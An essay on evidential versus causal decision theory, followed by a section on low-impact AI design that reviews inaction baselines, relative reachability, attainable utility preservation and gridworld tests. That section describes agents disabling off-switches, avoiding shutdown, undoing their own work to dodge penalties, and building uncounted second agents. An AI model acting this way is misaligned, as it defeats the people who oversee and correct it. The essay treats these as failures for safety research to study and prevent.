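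In this paper Levi says he never meant to show that act credences are incoherent. His argument depends on the assumption that these credences equal betting rates, and without that assumption he considers them useless for deliberation. Spohn likewise argued that act credences have no role in decision-making, because the agent simply chooses the act she likes best. Rabinowicz thinks they may have some use, since an agent can save time by not thinking hard about an unattractive option that she is unlikely to choose. He also asks why she should discard an opinion about herself when she starts deliberating, if she has learned nothing that undermines it.

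James Joyce gives act credences a larger role. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, explain that he agrees with Levi that an agent should never reason that she ought to do something because she is likely to do it. He therefore keeps act credences out of the calculation of expected utility, but he thinks they help to explain how deliberation leads to action. As the owner comes to see that leaving the computer alone is better, she becomes more confident that she will decide to do so, and she has made her decision when she is certain. These beliefs are self-fulfilling, so she can adopt them without prior evidence that they are true.

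On Joyce's account, the owner's forecast changes as she deliberates. If she starts out 50% confident that she will tamper, her forecast for a good week is 0.5. It rises to 0.58 when that confidence falls to 25%, and to 0.67 when she has firmly decided to leave the computer alone. The evidential version of Claim 1 is false until she decides and true afterwards, although nothing has happened to the computer.

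Liu and Price think the two sides disagree mostly about words. Frank Ramsey, who developed the betting account of credence in the 1920s, distinguished finding out whether something is true from making it true. In his model, a bet on one's own current choice is just an extra reward for choosing one way. Joyce counts a growing intention as a kind of belief, whereas Ramsey would put it in a separate category. One can also add act credences to the model trivially, for instance by giving the agent a phone that predicts her behaviour and counting its predictions as her own.

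*Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price 2019) defends a version of the strong thesis, using the idea that people normally "see through" questions about their own minds. If someone asks me whether I believe it is raining, I think about the weather, not my beliefs. Similarly, the owner of a bed and breakfast might ask a guest whether he will have toast and whether he expects to order toast today. While the guest is still deciding, he can answer the second question only by deciding whether to have toast.

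Alan Hájek defends act credences in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). He argues that an agent without them would have gaps in her credences whenever she deliberated, which would threaten the foundations of Bayesian theories of belief. Liu and Price discuss his example of a man choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq. The man believes that his wife will be worried if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he has no credence that he will go there, he can't have a credence that she will be worried.

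Liu and Price accept that the gaps spread, but they don't find this troubling. Suppose Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it, but has since found new evidence and is still considering it. She may have no settled credence that he is guilty, and so none that he will strike again. Such gaps are normal because real people need time to update their beliefs.

The spread of these gaps matters for Vassend's argument, because the computer's behaviour depends on what its owner does. For any event E that is more or less probable given an act A than given its absence, Rabinowicz notes that

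P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not-A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not-A)].

With a forecast of 7/12, the owner's credence in leaving the computer alone must be (7/12 − 1/3) / (2/3 − 1/3) = 0.75. If she has the forecast and the two conditional probabilities, she can't avoid having an act credence. With more options, the forecast may give only a range. If there were two ways of tampering, which would leave her with chances of 1/3 and 1/2, the same forecast would imply that her credence in leaving the computer alone is between 0.5 and 0.75. Levi's strong thesis excludes even this range, since on his view no probability distribution over her options is permissible.

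A strict follower of Spohn or Levi must therefore deny that the owner has a forecast for the computer while she is deliberating. Claims 1 and 2, in their evidential forms, would then compare conditional probabilities with a number that doesn't exist. Vassend can fairly say that his argument doesn't require act credences, but his principle of Extendability mentions the forecast, so his proof fails without one. The owner still has the conditional probabilities, and Levi accepts theories that evaluate options with them. She can compare 2/3 with 1/3 and leave the computer alone, but Claims 1 and 2 can no longer express her reasoning as they were supposed to.

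If Joyce, Rabinowicz and Hájek are right, she may have a forecast, and Claim 1 is false unless she is certain that she won't tamper. She should then accept Claim 1* instead. But Levi and Joyce agree that act credences shouldn't count for or against any option. The forecast is partly made up of act credences, so it is a strange standard for judging whether an act is idle, as in the case of the cook and her oven.

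The owner's opinion of her own self-control may still be useful. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, compares a would-be marathon runner who has kept only 30% of her exercise resolutions with one who has a 30% chance of getting a place by lottery. The first runner shouldn't treat giving up training like losing a lottery, because whether she keeps training is up to her. But her record can help her to plan, for example by finding people to support her. Likewise, the computer's owner shouldn't treat her 25% chance of tampering as another possible fault in the machine, but she might guard against it by lending her screwdriver to a neighbour.

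### Taking the conditional probabilities as given

Several reviewers and commentators told Vassend that an evidentialist doesn't need a view on either claim. EDT is a rule for choosing among acts given an agent's conditional probabilities, however the agent arrived at them. The owner's probability of a good week is 2/3 if she leaves the computer alone and 1/3 if she tampers with it, so EDT correctly recommends leaving it alone.

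Vassend answers that EDT would then be almost the same theory as CDT. In his example, which has the same structure as Cheryl's, a gene causes both smoking and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. If an evidentialist may choose her conditional probabilities however she likes, she can set P(cancer | smoking) equal to P(cancer | do(smoking)), and do the same for not smoking. EDT will then recommend smoking, as CDT does. Vassend assumes that no evidentialist would accept this trick, so there must be restrictions on how she can justify her probabilities. He thinks EDT can trivially imitate CDT if all kinds of causal reasoning are allowed.

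This last step goes too far, because an evidentialist can use causal beliefs as evidence without choosing her probabilities at will. Cheryl knows that bananas don't cause migraines, but she also knows that she has a potassium deficiency on 69% of the days when she eats a banana and on only about 3% of the others. If she set P(migraine | banana) to the interventional value of 0.26, she would ignore this evidence. The restriction Vassend asks for can be that credences must fit all the evidence, including evidence about causes.

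Isaacs and Levinstein write the two theories in a way that shows what still separates them. They divide each state into upstream factors, K, which the agent's acts don't influence, and downstream factors, C, which they do:

**EDT:** V(A) = Σ P(K | A) × Σ P(C | K & A) × U(K, C, A)

**CDT:** V(A) = Σ P(K) × Σ P(C | K & A) × U(K, C, A)

In each formula, the first sum runs over the upstream factors and the second over the downstream ones. The only difference is that EDT weights the upstream factors by their probability given the act, and CDT by their unconditional probability. Moving the line between upstream and downstream can change the result of the CDT formula but not of the EDT formula, where P(K | A) × P(C | K & A) is the probability of both factors given the act. So causal beliefs can influence the probabilities that either theorist uses, but only the causalist also needs them to apply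 her decision rule.

Two people can therefore agree on all the probabilities and causal facts in Cheryl's case and still give her different advice. The evidentialist uses the probability of a deficiency conditional on her choice, which is 0.69 if she eats a banana and 0.03 if she doesn't, whereas the causalist uses the unconditional probability of 0.2 for both. In the computer case, the upstream factors include the machine's present condition. The owner's choice is no evidence about that, so P(K | A) equals P(K) and the two theories agree. This agreement is due to the example and doesn't show that EDT has turned into CDT.

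Vassend's charge creates difficulties for evidentialists who want to avoid causal notions altogether, as many have. Such an evidentialist might base the figure for tampering on what happened to other people who opened their computers. But people are more likely to open a computer that is already failing, so she should look only at machines that were working about as well as hers. She could do this without causal vocabulary, by conditioning on everything she knows about her own machine. In practice, hardly anyone has such data, and she probably relies on the causal belief that people who tamper with computers they don't understand tend to break them.

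An evidentialist who answers the charge in this way also has to give up the idea that decision theory can ignore where an agent's credences come from. Borchert independently criticizes this idea in *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision*, where he argues against the slogan that decision theory is concerned only with the credences people actually have and not the ones they should have. He thinks theorists of rational choice can't always ignore questions about the nature of evidence.

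Vassend also objects that a complete theory of rational action should both identify the rational act and explain why it is rational. An evidentialist can reply that the owner should leave her computer alone because it will then be more likely to work, and that her causal beliefs explain why it will be. CDT also depends on causal beliefs that it doesn't supply.

Still, the complaint has some force when the owner has no numbers. If evidentialists can only tell her to compare her conditional probabilities, they haven't represented her reasoning.

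### The inference without exact numbers

Vassend invites evidentialists to find a better translation of the two claims. They can do so by comparing each act with the undisturbed course instead of the forecast. The owner's reasoning then has these premises:

- **Premise 1:** Every way of interfering gives the computer a worse chance of working than it has when nobody interferes.
- **Premise 2:** If she goes to the cinema, the computer has the same chance of working as it has when nobody interferes.

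It follows that going to the cinema gives the computer a better chance of working than any way of interfering does.

In evidential terms, let N be the proposition that nobody interferes with the computer, and let D be P(E₁ | N), the probability that it works in that case. Premise 1 is that P(E₁ | Aᵢ) < D for every interfering act Aᵢ. Premise 2 is that P(E₁ | cinema) = D. Therefore P(E₁ | Aᵢ) < P(E₁ | cinema) for every interfering act. The CDT argument has the same form, but it uses causal probabilities instead of conditional ones, and D is the probability of E₁ in the undisturbed system.

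The argument therefore works in any theory that gives each act a value of this kind. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* proposes a rival to both EDT and CDT. On his account, an option's value depends on the probability of a good outcome in possible worlds where the agent takes that option and everything her decision doesn't affect is as it actually is. The argument is still valid if the owner uses these probabilities instead.

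It also avoids Vassend's contradiction, because neither premise refers to the forecast. The owner who is 25% confident that she will tamper can accept both, since 1/3 is less than 2/3 and going to the cinema gives her 2/3. If she were 90% confident that she would tamper, her forecast would fall to about 0.37, but both premises would still be true. The premises would also make sense if she had no act credences.

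Nor does she need precise conditional probabilities. She might be sure only that the computer works in between 60% and 75% of weeks if nobody touches it, and that it would work in fewer than half if she tampered. Every combination in these ranges favours the cinema. The ranges can even overlap. Suppose she thinks the chance of a good week is between 50% and 75% if she leaves the computer alone, and is sure only that tampering would reduce it by at least ten percentage points. The chance after tampering could then be as high as 65%, but it would still be lower than the chance without tampering, whatever that is.

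The argument does assume, as Vassend's does, that the owner cares only about whether the computer works. Suppose a good week is worth £30 to her and tampering reduces its probability by 1/3, for an expected loss of £10. If she would get £12 worth of enjoyment from taking the machine apart, she should take it apart. To rule this out, she needs to know not just that tampering would do harm, but roughly how much.

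Vassend might object that Premise 2 is trivial, because going to the cinema is by definition a way of not interfering. But if "interfering" means only opening the computer or changing its settings, Premise 2 may be false for an owner who always shuts the computer in a hot cupboard when she goes out. The premise therefore requires a judgement about the particular act, as does his own version of Claim 1.

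He could also point out that "interfering" is a causal word. An evidentialist could avoid it by listing specific acts, such as opening the case or deleting files. But the owner has a more general belief that anything she might do to the computer would probably make it worse, because she doesn't understand how it works. This is a causal belief, and evidentialists who consider causation metaphysically suspect will have trouble explaining it. Other evidentialists can let her use it to support Premise 1, because their decision rule needs only the resulting comparison of conditional probabilities.

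The restated argument doesn't need Vassend's two distributions, P and Q, because D is a conditional probability within the distribution the owner already has. She also has an ordinary evidential reason to care about D, since nearly all her experience of the computer comes from weeks when nobody interfered with it.

The restated premises are as reliable in EDT as in CDT when the owner's choice is no evidence about the computer's condition. But suppose people tend to tamper with computers that are already failing, and the owner can't rule out that she is doing the same. Premise 1 could then be true in its evidential form even if tampering were harmless.

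## When doing nothing is only good news

An evidentialist who treats her own choice as a symptom can also make the opposite mistake and do nothing when she ought to act. This can happen when people tend to do nothing because all is well with them. Doing nothing is then a sign that all is well, even if it has no effect on whether all is well.

The standard example is about going to the doctor. Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, argues that if people used ordinary conditional probabilities to choose their acts, patients would avoid the doctor to make it less probable that they were seriously ill, and people would tamper with barometers to prevent storms. He cites his own book *Causality* (2000) and Brian Skyrms's *Causal Necessity* (1980) for the doctor example.

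Pearl gives no figures for the doctor example, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose that 10% of people have a certain illness, and that 80% of the ill and 10% of the healthy see a doctor. The illness kills 50% of the people who have it if they go untreated and 10% if they get treatment. Out of 1,000 people:

| | Ill | Healthy | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See a doctor | 80 | 90 | 8 | 4.7% |
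| Stay at home | 20 | 810 | 10 | 1.2% |

People who see a doctor die about four times as often as those who stay at home, even though treatment prevents four out of five deaths among the ill. This is because 47% of those who go are ill, compared with 2.4% of those who don't.

Sending a randomly chosen person to the doctor or keeping her at home leaves her probability of illness at 10%. Her risk of dying is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% if she goes and 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% if she stays at home. So a causal decision theorist who knows nothing else about her own health should go. An evidentialist who used the death rates in the table as her own conditional probabilities would stay at home.

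David Lewis complained in 1981 that EDT recommends managing the news and so "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein agree with him about EDT but not about his example, Newcomb's problem, because some other decision theories also recommend taking one box. The doctor example suits Lewis's complaint better, since hardly anyone would defend staying at home.

### Good news in the doctor and choke examples

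Leaving the automatic choke alone was also good news. The table compares a driver who is 80% confident of leaving it alone with a patient who thinks she is a typical member of the population.

| | Forecast | Given that she does nothing | If an intervention makes her do nothing | If an intervention makes her do the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car starts | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
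| The patient survives | 0.982 | 0.988 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The driver becomes more confident because not meddling improves the car's chances. The patient becomes more confident because people who stay at home are usually healthy, and this outweighs the risk that she is ill and will go untreated.

In the doctor example, illness is a confounder because it influences both whether people see a doctor and whether they die. Holding it fixed corrects the mistake. Seeing a doctor cuts the risk of death from 50% to 10% among the ill and makes no difference among the healthy. The driver's conditional probabilities need no such correction, because nothing influences both her act and whether the car starts.

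### Smokers and kittens

In the best-known case of this kind, which Vassend uses, a gene causes both smoking and cancer but smoking itself is harmless. An evidentialist who relied on the correlation would give up smoking because abstaining is a sign that she lacks the gene. Her mistake would be less serious than the patient's, since she would lose only the pleasure of smoking.

The smoking example is confusing because smoking does cause cancer. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) therefore uses an imaginary parasite that makes people fond of cats and also has unpleasant side effects. Somebody hands the agent a kitten. She would enjoy petting it, but people with the parasite are more likely to pet one, so EDT recommends leaving the kitten alone, while CDT recommends petting it.

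Everitt and colleagues also consider agents who make a series of choices, and find two natural ways to extend EDT to them. An action-evidential agent treats only her next act as evidence, whereas a policy-evidential agent treats her whole plan for the future that way. The two can disagree about whether to pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it.

Suppose that 10% of people have the parasite, that 80% of people with it and 20% of people without it would pet a kitten, and that the agent is certain to meet a kitten tomorrow. Having the parasite is as bad as losing £100, and the doctor charges £5. At a 10% risk, the visit is worth £10, so the action-evidential agent goes. The policy-evidential agent plans not to pet the kitten, which lowers her estimated probability of having the parasite to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.72), or about 2.7%. The visit is now worth less than £3 to her, so she doesn't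 go.

### The tickle defence

Defenders of EDT can reply with the tickle defence, since each of these agents knows things about herself that the population statistics leave out. Ellery Eells, who developed the defence in the early 1980s, argued that a rational agent always has access to a "metatickle", a proposition that describes her own beliefs and desires, so the defence doesn't depend on a craving or other noticeable feeling.

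Khan (2023) sets out the argument formally in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*. Let C be the common cause, A the act, S the state the agent cares about, and T the metatickle.

1. The common cause can influence a rational agent's act only through her beliefs and desires. Once these are fixed, it makes no further difference to what she does: P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not-C).
2. The agent knows her beliefs and desires, so P(T) = 1. Therefore P(A | C) = P(A | not-C).
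3. Probabilistic independence works in both directions, so P(C | A) = P(C | not-A). Her act is no longer evidence about the common cause.
4. Her act was evidence about the state only because it was evidence about the common cause. So P(S | A & T) = P(S | T).

If S is cancer, the fourth step means that smoking no longer gives the smoker evidence about whether she will get it, so she may as well enjoy smoking. In the doctor example, the common cause is the illness, and only the first three steps of the argument apply. The patient's choice no longer gives her evidence about whether she is ill, but it still affects whether she will die if she is.

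Suppose that 90% of the ill and 2.5% of the healthy have chest pain. Of the people with pain, 88% see a doctor, as do 8% of the people without it, and the illness affects who goes only through the pain. So, as before, 80% of the ill and 10% of the healthy see a doctor. But each person knows whether her chest hurts, so she can use the row of the next table that applies to her.

| | Probability of illness | Risk of death if she goes | Risk of death if she stays at home |
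|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 80% | 8% | 40% |
| No chest pain | 1.1% | 0.11% | 0.56% |

Going to the doctor divides the risk by five in each row. The death rate among people who stay at home is so low because 98% of them have no chest pain. Staying at home won't make a patient's pain go away, and an evidentialist who takes the pain into account will go to the doctor. Someone without pain would reduce her risk by less than half a percentage point, so she might reasonably decide not to bother. EDT and CDT agree about both patients.

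### How much an agent must know about herself

Eells's argument assumes that the common cause works only through the agent's beliefs and desires, that she believes this, and that she knows what she believes and wants. Lewis, quoted in Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023), accepted that a fully rational agent who knows her own mind can't face a Newcomb problem. But he thought decision theory should also apply to people who are only partly rational. Something other than their beliefs and desires may influence their choices, or they may be unable to tell how strong these are until they act.

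How much this matters depends on how much good the act does. In the doctor example, EDT recommends staying at home only if

0.5 × P(ill | stay) < 0.1 × P(ill | go),

which means that illness must be more than five times as probable given that the patient goes as given that she stays. In the whole population, it is almost 20 times as probable. Now suppose that among people with chest pain, the ill are more likely to go for some reason that none of them notices, so that 95% of the ill and 60% of the healthy go. A patient in pain is then 86% likely to be ill if she goes and 33% likely if she stays. Her choice is still evidence about her health, but her risk of death is 8.6% if she goes and 16.7% if she stays, so EDT correctly recommends going.

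The smoker has less room for error because smoking brings her only a little pleasure. If that pleasure has a value of 1 for her and cancer a value of -100, she will abstain whenever she thinks cancer is more than one percentage point more likely if she smokes than if she doesn't. So the tickle defence requires the most self-knowledge when the act itself makes little difference to the outcome. An evidentialist deciding whether to see a doctor will probably choose well even if she has only a rough idea of why she is considering it.

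### Judging an act after deciding on it

Richard Jeffrey proposed a test that doesn't require the agent to know all her motives. She asks whether, given that she has decided on an act, carrying it out would still look better than doing something else. If so, the act is ratifiable. Jeffrey's idea is that the decision already gives her whatever news the act would bring.

Suppose the patient knows only the population statistics, and that people almost always do what they decide to do. If she has decided to go, she is 47% likely to be ill. Her risk of death is then 4.7% if she goes and 23.5% if she stays at home instead, so going is ratifiable. If she has decided to stay at home, she is only 2.4% likely to be ill, and her risk is 1.2% if she stays and 0.24% if she goes instead. Staying at home is therefore not ratifiable, as long as she cares only about survival.

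Jeffrey's test works only if illness influences what people decide but not whether they stick to their decisions. But some people who decide to stay at home may go to the doctor after all because they suddenly get much worse. Going would then be bad news even for someone who had already decided against it, and staying at home might pass the test.

### Getting there by deliberation

Jeffrey also held that agents act on the beliefs and desires they have at the end of deliberation, when their acts bring them no further news. Brian Skyrms doubted that deliberation would always bring agents to that point. In his model, an agent becomes more confident that she will perform whichever act currently looks better to her. As her confidence grows, her act becomes weaker evidence about the state of the world.

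In Newcomb's problem, an undecided evidentialist in this model leans towards taking one box. As she grows more confident that she will, the probability of the million given one box and its probability given two boxes move closer together. When they differ by only 0.001, the higher chance of the million from taking one box is worth £1,000, the amount in the clear box. The two acts then look equally good, so she stops deliberating, almost certain that she will take one box. She ends up certain of taking both boxes only if she was nearly certain of it to begin with.

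Huttegger changes one of Skyrms's assumptions. In his model, the agent keeps learning about her own inclinations even when the two acts look equally good, so the two conditional probabilities continue to converge. She may lean towards one box at first, but once the correlation is weak enough she begins to favour taking both, and she eventually becomes certain that she will. He asks why a rational agent would stop thinking while her choice was still correlated with the contents of the box, since further thought might explain the correlation. He adds that the indecision in Skyrms's model is fragile, because she would start deliberating again if the correlation weakened slightly more.

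The patient could reason in a similar way. The statistics make her inclined to stay at home, but then she thinks about why she was considering a visit. Going looks better once illness is less than five times as probable if she goes as it is if she stays, so the correlation doesn't have to disappear completely.

Huttegger admits that deliberation doesn't always remove enough of the correlation. He expects it to remove enough for an agent who acts "with integrity", meaning that only her beliefs, her desires and a decision rule she endorses determine what she does. If she thinks that hidden factors also influence her, she may never discover them by reflection. He argues against Lewis that philosophers should compare the best versions of the two theories, and that CDT is demanding too, since it requires credences about all the relevant causal relationships. This is a fair way to compare ideals,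 but it doesn't help the partly rational people Lewis was worried about. A causalist who can't explain why she feels like staying at home can still disregard that feeling as evidence and go to the doctor.

Khan objects that the reconciliation doesn't extend to a problem called Death in Damascus. Death tells Tereza that he is coming for her tomorrow, and he is very good at predicting where she will be. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo at a small cost. An ordinary evidentialist stays, since Death will probably find her in either city and fleeing costs extra. A simple causalist can't settle on either, because as soon as she leans towards one city, the other looks safer. More sophisticated causalists would have her flee with a probability slightly under one half. Khan shows that on Huttegger's approach, the result depends on exactly how the conditional probabilities converge, so an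 evidentialist needs further, questionable assumptions to agree with these causalists. In Newcomb's problem, how they converge doesn't affect the agent's final choice.

Khan's objection doesn't affect the patient much. Going to the doctor is no worse for her survival than staying at home, whether or not she is ill, whereas staying in Damascus is better than fleeing in one state of the world and worse in the other.

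### Holding the right things fixed

An evidentialist could avoid the need for self-knowledge by holding the confounder itself fixed. *Egan and Agents* proposes a modified EDT along these lines. The agent looks for a feature that matters to her evaluation and is correlated with her acts but causally independent of them. She then holds this feature fixed as a hypothesis and checks whether EDT was misleading her. The patient can do this with her illness even if she does not know why she wants to stay at home. But she must already know that her choice does not affect whether she is ill, which is a causal judgement.

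Pearl, in *Simpson's Paradox, Actions, Decisions, and Free Will*, a set of lecture slides, makes a similar recommendation in verse: evidence that an act provides about its motives should never help anyone decide whether to perform it. He also shows how much depends on choosing the right factor to hold fixed. In his example, 20 of 40 patients who take a drug recover, compared with 16 of 40 who don't. When he divides the patients into men and women, the result reverses:

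| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| All patients | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

Men are more likely than women both to take the drug and to recover. This confounding makes the drug look helpful overall, and doing nothing look worse than it is, even though the drug harms both sexes. Patients should go by the figures for their own sex and not take the drug.

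Pearl then keeps the numbers but replaces sex with blood pressure, which the drug affects. Some of the drug's benefit may come from its effect on blood pressure, and holding blood pressure fixed would hide that benefit, so patients should now use the combined figures and take the drug. An evidentialist can reach both answers without explicitly causal reasoning, because when she chooses, she knows her sex but not what her blood pressure will be afterwards.

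This shortcut fails in a third version, in which the two groups own different types of car. In Pearl's case, the combined figures are again correct, even though patients may have bought their cars long before they fell ill. This can happen if one hidden factor influences which car people buy and whether they take the drug, while another influences which car they buy and whether they recover. Taking the drug becomes evidence about the second factor only when the patient takes her car into account. An evidentialist who adds her car to her evidence will therefore refuse a drug that would help her, since refusing it is good news among owners of either type of car. If she also knows the motives through which the first factor influences her choice, the misleading correlation disappears and she will take the drug.

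## AI designs that measure impact against doing nothing

The computer's owner judges each way of tampering by comparing it with leaving the machine alone. Some AI researchers have tried to build a similar comparison into the goals of artificial agents. They mostly work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A designer who wants a robot to carry a box across a room can reward it for arriving, but she is unlikely to think of subtracting points for every vase it might break on the way. If the robot is rewarded only for arriving, it will break a vase if that shortens its path.

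Low-impact design tries to solve this problem without a list of everything that could go wrong. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe the aim as an AI that achieves its task while doing as little else in the world as possible. The hope is that "as little else as possible" is easier to specify than the full range of human values. Most proposals have the same general form:

total reward = task reward − λ × d(actual state, baseline state)

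The baseline state is a way the world might have been, d measures how far the actual state is from it, and λ is a weight the designer chooses.

The weight λ must be small enough that the agent still makes the changes its task requires. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares a robot that could break a vase by taking a short cut with one that has to break eggs to make an omelette. Suppose the short cut is worth 1 point, the omelette is worth 50, and either breakage counts as a deviation of 1. With any λ between 1 and 50, the first robot goes round the vase and the second still breaks the eggs.

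### Three baselines

Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind used examples with conveyor belts to show how much depends on the baseline. One belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break unless somebody removes it. Another carries sushi to a hungry customer.

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. This works well when the agent is the only thing that can change the world. On the sushi belt, the customer eats the sushi, so the starting state can't be restored and the agent is penalized for a change it did not cause. It can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt before the customer gets it. Researchers call this interference. For the same reason, an agent with some unrelated task would rescue the vase even if its owners meant to throw it away.

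The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had never acted. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) used a world in which nobody ever switches the AI on. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But if the agent's task is to rescue the vase, an intact vase counts as a deviation, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted.

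Suppose an episode lasts 20 steps, and the vase would break on step 5 if left on the belt. The agent gets 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, but loses 1 point for every step on which the vase is intact but would have been broken if the agent had done nothing. If it rescues the vase and then stands still, it loses a point on each of steps 5 to 20 and finishes with 34. If it collects the reward and puts the vase back, so that it breaks on step 7, it loses only 2 points and finishes with 48. Undoing its own work in this way to get closer to the baseline is called offsetting.

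To prevent this, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline in *Conservative Agency*, which is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. The agent is penalized once for taking the vase off the belt. After that, doing nothing would leave the vase off the belt, so the agent receives no further penalty for standing still but a new one for putting the vase back.

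Comparing the states just after each action would miss delayed effects. A vase that the agent has just put on a conveyor belt is still whole, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. Designers therefore compare a future in which the agent acts once and then does nothing with a future in which it does nothing from the start.

The stepwise baseline also removes some offsetting that people would want. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and shutting the door behind it doesn't cancel that penalty. If the measure counts changes in either direction, shutting the door adds a further penalty, because the vase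 would have broken had the agent done nothing at that point.

Krakovna and other colleagues suggested in 2020 that designers could allow all offsetting and keep rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays complete. The agent would then have no reason to put the rescued vase back. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward high enough to stop the agent from putting the vase back might also lead it to ignore the harmful side effects of completing the task. Some tasks have no clear point of completion, and an agent that still receives reward after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off. Lindner and colleagues conclude that nobody has found a baseline that permits only the desirable kind of offsetting.

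### Two measures of deviation

A designer also has to choose how to measure the distance between two states. If the measure is how hard it is to get from the actual state back to the baseline, every irreversible change gets the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no extra penalty for breaking a hundred.

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed, counts how many possibilities the agent has lost. Let R(s; x) be the reachability of state x from state s. It is the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps needed to get from s to x by the best route and γ is a discount factor no greater than 1. If γ is 1, reachability is simply the chance of ever getting there. The deviation of the actual state s from the baseline s′ is

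d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where the sum runs over all the states x and |S| is their number.

A robot can stand in ten places in a room with two vases. Each vase is whole or broken, so there are 40 states, all reachable while both vases are whole. If the robot breaks one vase, it can never return to the 20 states in which that vase is whole, so with γ = 1 the deviation is 0.5. If it breaks both, it can no longer reach 30 of the states, and the deviation is 0.75.

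Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer picks a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward of that kind the agent could collect if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Write ∅ for the action of doing nothing. Then

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

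and the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s),

where R is the task reward and Scale(s) is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅). Random goals can be useful here because abilities overlap. Breaking a vase affects every goal that involves the vase, probably including whatever the designer forgot to mention.

Relative reachability penalises only losses of options, while attainable utility preservation also penalises gains, because designers may want to switch an agent off and correct it. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, an agent that disables its off-switch has more options than if it had done nothing, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it.

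### The gridworld experiments

Both teams tested their designs in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. Krakovna and colleagues trained agents for 10,000 episodes with every combination of baseline and deviation measure. They chose the best of eight penalty weights for each environment and averaged the results over 20 runs. On their scale, 1 is the behaviour the designers want and 0 is the behaviour they want to avoid.

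On the sushi belt, both relative reachability and attainable utility scored 0 with the starting-state baseline, because the agents removed the dish. With either inaction baseline, both measures scored close to 1. On the vase belt, relative reachability with discounting scored 0 with the inaction baseline, because the agents put the vase back, but every measure did well with the stepwise baseline. Agents with no penalty scored 0.8 on the sushi belt and 0.98 on the vase belt, so in the cases that scored 0, the penalties caused the bad behaviour they were supposed to prevent.

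Turner and colleagues tested the designs in five gridworlds, using 30 random auxiliary goals. The agent should avoid a different behavior in each: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to somebody. The table shows which designs achieved the best outcome in each gridworld.

| Design | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
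|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility, inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, penalising losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

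The stepwise agent in the table planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world. A version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test. It could do nothing now and still disable the switch on the next step, so a one-step comparison showed hardly any difference between disabling the switch now and doing nothing. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.996 and a single auxiliary goal of staying switched on, the penalty for disabling the switch would be 1, but it would be 250 if the comparison were with actually being shut down.

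These results are a proof of concept from small worlds. Exact relative reachability requires computing how reachable every state is from every other, which is impossible in a realistic environment. Krakovna and colleagues adopted the stepwise baseline in a later version of their paper, and in 2020 Turner and others applied attainable utility preservation to more complex simulations.

Later work has found gaps in what the two measures protect. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) points out that when an AI assistant helps one person, a state may stay reachable even though only the assistant, and no longer a bystander, can bring it about. Neither measure would then register the bystander's loss. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) likewise notes that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options. Naiff and Goel describe a resulting loophole,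 in which an agent that may not increase its own abilities builds a second agent whose abilities don't count.

### Why the null act costs nothing

With the stepwise baseline, the penalty for doing nothing is always zero, because the formula compares the null act with itself:

Penalty(s, ∅) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, ∅) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| = 0.

The other baselines don't guarantee this. An agent with the starting-state baseline is penalized for letting the customer eat the sushi, and an agent with the inaction baseline can do nothing without penalty only if it has never changed anything.

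Any act with a positive penalty will therefore lose to the null act if λ is large enough. In the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, reaching the goal earned 1 point but ended the episode, after which the agent could pursue none of its auxiliary goals. The penalty was then equal to the scale, so the net reward was 1 − λ. When λ was greater than 1, the agent never went to the goal.

The driver leaves a working choke alone for a different reason. Suppose a low-impact agent has to decide whether to force a rich mixture. Its task reward is the chance that the car starts, and the deviation is the chance that forcing changes the mixture from what the choke would have set.

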